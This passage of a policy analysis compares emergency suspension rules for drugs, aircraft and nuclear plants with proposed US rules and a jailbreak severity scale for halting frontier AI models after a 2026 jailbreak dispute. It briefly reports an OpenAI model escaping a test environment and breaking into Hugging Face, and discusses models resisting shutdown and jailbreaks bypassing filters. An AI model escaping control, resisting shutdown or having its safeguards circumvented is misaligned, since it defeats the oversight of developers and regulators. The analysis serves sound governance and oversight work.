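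Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Backfitting*, a new demand normally has to pass two tests. It must substantially increase the protection of public health, safety or security, and the increase must justify the direct and indirect costs. These costs include the owner's losses while the plant is shut for the work. The NRC can skip the tests in three situations:

- The plant does not comply with its license, the rules or the owner's written commitments.
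- The change is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public.
- The NRC is redefining how much protection counts as adequate.

The nuclear regulator has to document its reasons, but in an emergency it may do so after acting. If a plant's owner can reach the required level of protection in more than one way, the owner can usually choose which to use.

The NRC separates basic safety from extra safety as a result of a lawsuit. In 1985 it added the cost test to an older rule. Environmental Law Reporter's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* summarizes the court's ruling that the agency may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection means. Under the 1988 version of the rule, the NRC considers cost only for improvements beyond that minimum.

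Owners also benefit from a presumption that a plant that follows the rules is safe enough. In its explanation of the 1988 rule, the NRC wrote that the presumption "can be overcome only by significant new information" or by showing that the rules miss a significant safety issue. An industry commenter quotes that passage in the NRC's *Backfitting and Issue Finality Assessment* to argue against a later set of demands. The presumption would give owners little protection if the NRC could call any improvement necessary for adequate protection, a phrase it has never defined with a number. In practice, much of the restraint on the NRC comes from having to write down a finding, which an owner can contest.

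The NRC uses an order under 10 C.F.R. 2.202 to stop or change a plant quickly. The order has to describe the violation or hazard and tell the owner about its right to a hearing. It can take effect immediately if the NRC explains why safety requires that or finds that the violation was willful. The owner can then ask a hearing officer to lift the immediate effect, without waiting for a decision on the whole case, on the ground that the order is based on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error".

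In March 2012, the NRC used this procedure on American reactors. A year earlier, a tsunami had cut the power at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and the accident showed that approved plants lacked an important safeguard. The NRC ordered reactor owners to prepare to keep the fuel cool through a long loss of power, which it found necessary for adequate protection. The order took effect at once, but owners had until the end of 2016 at the latest to finish, and the reactors kept running.

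The NRC can also shut down a plant because of its operators' conduct, even when no equipment has failed. In March 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to stop operating after learning that control room staff had been sleeping on duty. The first reactor restarted about two years later, after the owner had reorganized its management and the NRC had agreed that the plant was ready.

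In July 2026, the NRC proposed making nuclear approvals harder to reopen. The proposal would "raise the threshold" for design changes during construction, Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reported. For example, the NRC could no longer change a certified design simply to make plants more standardized. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives February 26, 2027, as the expected date of the final rule.

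### How the systems compare

| | Drugs | Aircraft | Nuclear plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for urgent action | An imminent hazard to public health | An unsafe condition likely in other aircraft of the same design | A hazard or willful violation that cannot wait for a hearing |
| Evidence | Harm expected during the ordinary process, weighed against the harm of losing the drug | Accident findings and estimates of risk to the fleet | A written finding, which may follow a backfit if the need is urgent |
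| Notice | Promptly after the suspension | None required before an emergency order | None required before an immediately effective order |
| Appeal | Expedited hearing, then the courts | Federal appeals court | Hearing, with an early challenge to the order's immediate effect, then the courts |
| Route back | A new finding on safety, sometimes with restricted distribution | A directive listing repairs and training | Meeting the terms of the order, with NRC agreement to restart |

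Drug, aircraft and nuclear regulators give companies little warning when they suspend an approval in an emergency. Companies are protected afterwards, because they can challenge the suspension at a hearing or in court and they know what conditions they must meet to return. This protection can be slow, and a drug company that wins its hearing after six months has still lost six months of sales.

The systems protect the public less evenly. The health secretary *may* suspend a dangerous drug, and the emergency clause sets no deadline for a decision. The NRC "shall always" require a change that it finds necessary for adequate protection. It can avoid making that finding, but must act once it has made it. The FAA had no comparable requirement in December 2018, when it predicted 15 crashes and judged that the remedy could wait.

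### Where AI models differ

Drug, aircraft and nuclear regulators approve things that change little afterwards. A manufacturer can't change a drug's formula or an aircraft's flight controls without going back to the regulator, but AI developers change their filters within weeks and replace whole models within months. Tysabri took 16 months to return and the 737 MAX took 20, and a leading AI model could be obsolete after a suspension that long. A finding about one version of a model is also weak evidence about the next.

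Misuse of an AI model also differs from a drug's side effects or an aircraft fault because attackers adapt to precautions and look for whatever a filter misses. The FAA could warn every MAX pilot about a fault because pilots would use the warning to avoid a crash, but publishing the details of a jailbreak would instruct attackers as well as warn defenders. Tysabri's restrictions worked because patients and doctors wanted to avoid the brain infection PML, whereas a criminal could sign a promise to use a model responsibly and then ignore it.

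Of the three, nuclear regulation is the closest parallel to oversight of dual-use research and AI models, because the NRC has to protect plants against attackers as well as accidents. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, it ordered plant owners to tighten security immediately. It made the orders public but kept the specific measures secret, so everyone could know that the NRC had changed a rule, without this helping an attacker.

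AI regulators also have no accident statistics. Estimates of phenformin deaths differed by a factor of 15, but even the lowest, four a month, was enough to support a suspension. Nobody has a comparable minimum estimate of the harm that jailbroken models cause, because attackers hide their methods and victims rarely learn which tools they used. Officials must rely on tests, which measure what a model can do but not how often people will use it that way.

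Even with accident statistics, regulators would still need to use judgment. The FAA had a crash, a fleet size and a method for combining them, but its estimate still depended on a guess about how many pilots would react in time. In the dispute over Fable 5, the corresponding guess was how much of the model's hacking ability Amazon's bypass had made available.

A hosted AI model is also easier to halt than a drug or an aircraft. Phenformin patients needed weeks to change treatment safely, and airlines had to store hundreds of aircraft and test each one before it flew again. Anthropic shut off Fable 5 in an evening and could restore it just as quickly. Officials who are unsure about a hosted model can therefore stop it briefly while they test it, with less disruption than grounding a fleet, provided they do the tests and then decide whether to restore it.

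## Which rules would make AI review more predictable?

A short halt for testing works only if someone has decided beforehand who runs the tests, how long they have and what result ends the halt. Nobody had decided these things in June 2026. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, argued that the industry had elaborate procedures for turning models on but no procedure for turning one off. He asked for a stated threshold, a written reason, a way to contest the decision and an independent check on it. Mozilla had an interest in the matter because an earlier Mythos model had helped its Firefox team fix 271 bugs in a single release. But Anthropic and members of Congress from both parties have proposed much the same rules.

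### Four proposals and where they stand

Dario Amodei published Anthropic's proposal on June 10, two days before the order. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared AI models to aircraft and proposed that outsiders test the most powerful models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. If the tests showed unacceptable risk, the government would be able to block or reverse a release. He wanted this power limited to those four dangers, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

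Under the plan summarized in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the rules would cover only models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations by developers that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its dominance. The thresholds would spare small startups, but compliance costs would burden a mid-sized rival more than they would Anthropic. OpenAI had made a milder proposal eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) pointed out that the outside evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block a release.

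U.S. House members introduced three bills relevant to the June dispute: the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026).

| Bill | Main sponsors | What developers would have to do | Who could halt a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act, June | Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Report dangerous abilities and incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days | Nobody |
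| FRONTIER Act, July | Jay Obernolte (Republican), Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Publish safety plans and, if very large, hire a licensed outside verifier | The Commerce Secretary |
| AI Kill Switch Act, July | Ted Lieu (Democrat), Moran | Keep the technical ability to slow or shut off a model | The Homeland Security Secretary |

None of the three appears to have become law by early December 2026. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pushed for a September committee vote on the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). As of September 17, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Rep. Ted Lieu wanted the Kill Switch Act passed within the year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*).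 Bills that have not passed by the time this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

### Putting the scope of a review in writing

Anthropic believed the government had approved Fable 5, but officials acted as though they had not. A written statement could have prevented that by naming the version reviewers tested, the safeguards in place, the risks they examined and the date the result expires.

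The FRONTIER Act comes closest to requiring an independent assessment of a model's safeguards. A developer with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years would have to hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Commerce Department. At least every six months, this verifier would report what it examined, the period it covered, the methods it used, and what it could not see. But the report would cover the company's overall risk management, so a report from March would not show whether a particular model's filters were good enough in June. The developer itself would write the report on each new model.

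Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, thought there would be pressure to complete pre-release approvals quickly. In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), she proposed assessing each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter, because staff can misuse an unreleased model and adversaries can steal it. Regular assessments would suit the verifiers' schedule, but somebody would still have to check the final filters, which developers often finish last.

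Readers may also mistake a statement of scope for a certificate of safety. Listing what the testers did not establish would reduce that risk. For Fable 5, the list would have included the British institute's unfinished attempt at a universal jailbreak, and officials would have had to decide before June 9 whether to accept that gap in the testing.

### Deciding in advance what reopens a review

NIAID set a tenfold limit on virus growth, so EcoHealth knew which result should stop the work. The FRONTIER Act has a looser trigger. A verifier has seven days to report new information or a model change that undermines its earlier finding. The developer then has seven days to respond, and the verifier has another seven to judge the response. If the verifier sees an imminent catastrophe, it must alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

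Developers would also have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", such as stolen model weights or a model that escapes control. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, noted that three of the four kinds of incident require no actual harm, but that the government could still act only on large events. Amazon's jailbreak doesn't fit any of the four kinds, so the 72-hour deadline would not have applied to it.

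Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act is broader. Developers would report abilities that could materially speed up attacks on important software, and near misses that ended well only through luck. To encourage candor, the bill bars governments from using these reports to regulate the developer, but it lets them use the reports to prevent a risk to national security, the reason officials gave for the June order. So a developer could still fear that its report would get its model shut down.

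Fixed triggers are easy to game. A developer could block the exact prompt that someone reported without fixing the underlying weakness, or a competitor could wait until a rival's launch day to report a jailbreak. These problems matter less if a trigger starts a new review instead of halting the model. Testers can then try variations on the reported prompt, and a well-timed report takes up some of the rival's staff time without halting its product.

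### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) explains that the jailbreak scale Anthropic began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft and Google follows the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rank software flaws. In a fuller draft soon after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic proposed scoring a jailbreak on capability gain (what it adds to the tools attackers already have), breadth (how many kinds of target or attack it works for), ease of weaponization, and discoverability.

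The four scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Adding them is defensible because each level is meant to be several times worse than the one below. The factors behind expected harm multiply, and adding scores amounts to multiplying those factors if each point stands for a multiple. For example, if each point means three times the harm, a jailbreak that scores 3 for capability gain and 1 for discoverability is as serious as one that scores 1 and 3, other things being equal. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0 whatever its other scores, because it gives attackers nothing new and so adds no harm, however easy it is to find.

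The baseline rises as other tools improve. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found it then would have scored high, but one that finds it today scores zero, since every scanner detects it. This is the right way to measure marginal risk, but it means that if several companies release models with the same dangerous ability, a jailbreak of any one of them looks harmless. The industry can therefore lower its scores by releasing more such models.

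0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the scoring method of a bug bounty program for AI models, takes nearly the opposite approach. It bases 40 percent of a jailbreak's score on how many vendors and models it works on, and the rest on how many subjects it covers and how dangerous the outputs are. A jailbreak that works on one of five vendors and one of five models can score at most 6.8 out of 10. This method suits someone deciding which techniques the whole industry should fix first, but it would underrate the kind of jailbreak officials feared in June, one that opened up only the most dangerous model.

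Anthropic's draft leaves undecided who assigns the score, which tools count as widely available, and what a government should do at each level. The scale covers only hacking. Anthropic promises to start work immediately on the most severe jailbreaks, but the scale does not commit officials to any action.

Who assigns the score matters most. Anthropic judged every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by June 30 to be minor. By its tests, Amazon's finding would probably score zero for capability gain and be rated CJS-0, although it had led to a worldwide shutdown. Officials who believed that the bypass exposed the model's full hacking ability would have given it a 4. With a shared scale, both sides would have seen which fact they disagreed about, but the scale would not have resolved the disagreement.

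The companies drafting the scale also have a stake in the results. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell access to Fable 5 through their cloud services, so they lose revenue when the government halts it. The draft limits self-serving scores in part by letting reviewers raise the calculated level but never lower it. But the calculation starts with capability gain, which the developer is best placed to measure and has the most reason to understate. The companies know these attacks well and should help write the scale, but CAISI or another outside body should maintain it and settle disputed scores.

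### Matching the response to the danger

Lieu complained in *AI is already too powerful* (2026) that in June the government had no options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. His Kill Switch Act lists milder options. Developers would have to be able to cut off particular accounts or shut a model down. The Homeland Security Secretary would consider whether to require them also to be able to slow a model, disable one of its abilities or move customers to an earlier version. After an incident, the Secretary could order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. Companies that ignored a shutdown order could pay up to $20 million a day, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

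The bill would not have applied to Fable 5, because it deals with models that act against their developer's intentions, for example by resisting shutdown, and Amazon's researchers had got a model to do what the researchers wanted. The bill may not cover the incident Lieu cites to support it either. In July an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Officials could argue that the test ended when the model escaped, but the text does not settle this.

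Neither the bills nor Anthropic's scale matches each level of danger to a response. A table like this one would do so, though the deadlines are only illustrative:

| Level | Developer's duty | Government's options |
|---|---|---|
| CJS-0, informational | Keep a record | None |
| CJS-1, low | Repair within 30 days | Ask for progress |
| CJS-2, medium | Repair within 7 days and tell CAISI | Retest the repair |
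| CJS-3, high | Tighten filters within a day, then repair within 7 days | Restrict the affected ability if the repair is late |
| CJS-4, critical | Switch off the affected ability at once | Suspend the model if the ability can't be isolated |

The two sides will sometimes disagree by several levels, as they would have in June, so the table needs a rule for disputes, such as treating a disputed jailbreak as CJS-3 for up to five days while an outside tester checks it. Stricter filters frustrate users far less than a shutdown does.

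### Who sees the evidence, and who judges it

Anthropic complained that officials described the June evidence to it only verbally, and Krikorian noted that outsiders had no public information to check either side's account. Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order would have to describe the danger "with reasonable particularity". At a hearing, the company could see everything the Commerce Secretary relied on, and the Secretary would have to show that the evidence was adequate.

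Officials have good reasons to keep some of that evidence secret, especially intelligence findings that could expose their sources. The bill allows redactions in published orders and a classified annex for Congress, but its rule on showing evidence to the company has no exception for classified material. Officials might respond by leaving the NSA's best findings out of the record, which would make the hearing less useful. Showing those findings to a few company employees with security clearances would be better.

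The hearing would also come late. A company has ten days to apply, and the Secretary then has 30 days to decide. None of the bills would give a developer the technical evidence within a day or two of a halt, when it could still help with the repair.

Predictable rules should also treat similar models alike. Anthropic wants rules "applied equally across frontier model developers". In June, if the jailbreak offered nothing more than GPT-5.5 did, that would have meant either leaving Fable 5 online or stopping GPT-5.5 as well. The FRONTIER Act doesn't require equal treatment. If the Commerce Secretary has published test methods, the Secretary must apply them before making a final finding, but the Act doesn't require the Secretary to publish any or to test competing models. Equal treatment also has limits, because no American order can recall Kimi K2.7, whose weights anyone can download, and officials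 may not have time to compare models fairly in an emergency.

The bills do least to make the decision-maker independent. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary, who signed the June letter, would issue the order, hold the hearing and decide whether to lift the halt. The Secretary would have to consult the new undersecretary for AI security, who could not block anything. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company would have 48 hours to ask the Homeland Security Secretary to reconsider, and five days of silence would count as a refusal.

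The FRONTIER Act would bar judges from reviewing a provisional order, which can last 45 days, except on constitutional grounds. Legion LegalTech was able to sue 11 days after the June letter, so a company could have less access to the courts under this bill than it had in June. The Kill Switch Act would allow an immediate petition to a federal appeals court. Nuclear plant owners, who can challenge an order's immediate effect at once, have a better arrangement than either bill would provide.

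### Conditions for return and an end date

The FRONTIER Act's strongest rules cover how a halt ends. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it and describe any repair that would remove the danger. When the developer meets the conditions, the Secretary "shall" lift the order. The developer can apply to have the order lifted at any time and must get an answer within 14 days. A provisional order lapses within 45 days. A final order lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary renews it with a new written finding based on the facts at that time.

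Those terms address the worst feature of the 2025 research halt, in which tuberculosis projects have waited more than a year for the government to finish its own paperwork. But if officials are slow or distracted, an order could lapse while the danger remains. Allowing renewal on a new finding is a reasonable safeguard, since a government that still believes a model is dangerous should be able to explain why every three months. The deadlines are generous, though, since Fable 5 came back after 18 days, well before the first deadline would have passed.

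### Emergencies and presidents

The FRONTIER Act, much like drug law, allows faster action when attackers are already at work. The Secretary can skip advance notice by explaining in writing why there is no time for it, and can act on a preliminary judgment before testers have finished. In June officials spent about a day on calls before they sent the letter, so writing a page of reasons would hardly have delayed them.

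The objection that a president can override the rules is harder to answer. A president can end a framework that rests on an executive order, as the fate of the 2024 pathogen policy showed, but a statute is much harder to set aside. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the FRONTIER Act's emergency power would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The bill's text applies this limit to the president too, and a developer could sue over any action that bypassed the process.

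That still leaves two ways around the law. Officials could give another ground, such as the risk of foreign military use that Lutnick's letter cited, though a judge might find it to be a pretext. They could also ask a company to wait, as they did with GPT-5.6. The bill covers any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a release, which might include a request, but to enforce that, OpenAI would have had to sue the government whose goodwill it was trying to keep. A president could also use the official process by telling the Commerce Secretary to sign an order, as Trump did in June.

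### Replaying June 11 to 30

The table applies the FRONTIER Act to the suspension because the other two bills could not have covered it. It assumes Anthropic would have applied on June 13 to have the order lifted.

| Date | What happened | Under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| June 11 | Amazon's chief executive warns the Treasury secretary | The same |
| June 12 | Officials demand a shutdown within 90 minutes, then send the letter | The Secretary could still stop the model that day, but would have to describe the danger, state the conditions for return and explain any lack of notice |
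| June 15 | Moussouris publishes her assessment of Amazon's research | Deadline for sending Congress the order and its basis |
| June 16 | Talks end without an agreement | Anthropic waits for an answer to its application |
| June 26 | Selected users regain Mythos 5 | The answer is due the next day |
| June 30 | The department lifts the controls | Without a decision to lift it, the order could last until as late as July 27 |

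Fable 5 could therefore have gone offline on the same evening and stayed off for just as long. The legal test would have been stricter, because an order requires a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Help with a cyberweapon counts only if it is not otherwise publicly available. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's finding fell well short of that. But the Secretary would have made the first judgment alone, and no court could have reviewed the evidence before the model came back.

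The conditions for return would have made a clearer difference. Officials gave Anthropic two different conditions in June. A written order would have had to name the conditions from the start, so Anthropic's engineers would have known what to repair. The Secretary alone would also have decided when the repair was good enough, without agency heads having to approve each change. That might have saved some days, but probably not the whole two weeks, because Anthropic still had to build the new filter.

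The fuller set of rules would have changed more. Suppose both sides had agreed on the severity scale and the rule for disputed scores before June 9. On June 12 Anthropic would have tightened its filters and received the technical evidence, and an outside tester would have tried Amazon's bypass on tasks that weaker models fail. The result would have come by about June 17. If the bypass exposed only ordinary bug-finding, Fable 5 would have stayed online throughout while Anthropic made its repair. If it exposed Mythos-level hacking, officials would have suspended the model until the new filter was ready. That is roughly what happened, but the suspension would have started five days later and the public would have known the reason.

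If the danger was real, the gentler approach would have given attackers those five days to exploit it. If officials had already confirmed Mythos-level hacking on June 12, they would have been right to skip the wait.

Mythos 5 is the easier case, because it had no hacking filters to bypass. If officials distrusted some of Anthropic's partners, the FRONTIER Act would have let them restrict those organisations by name while the others kept access.
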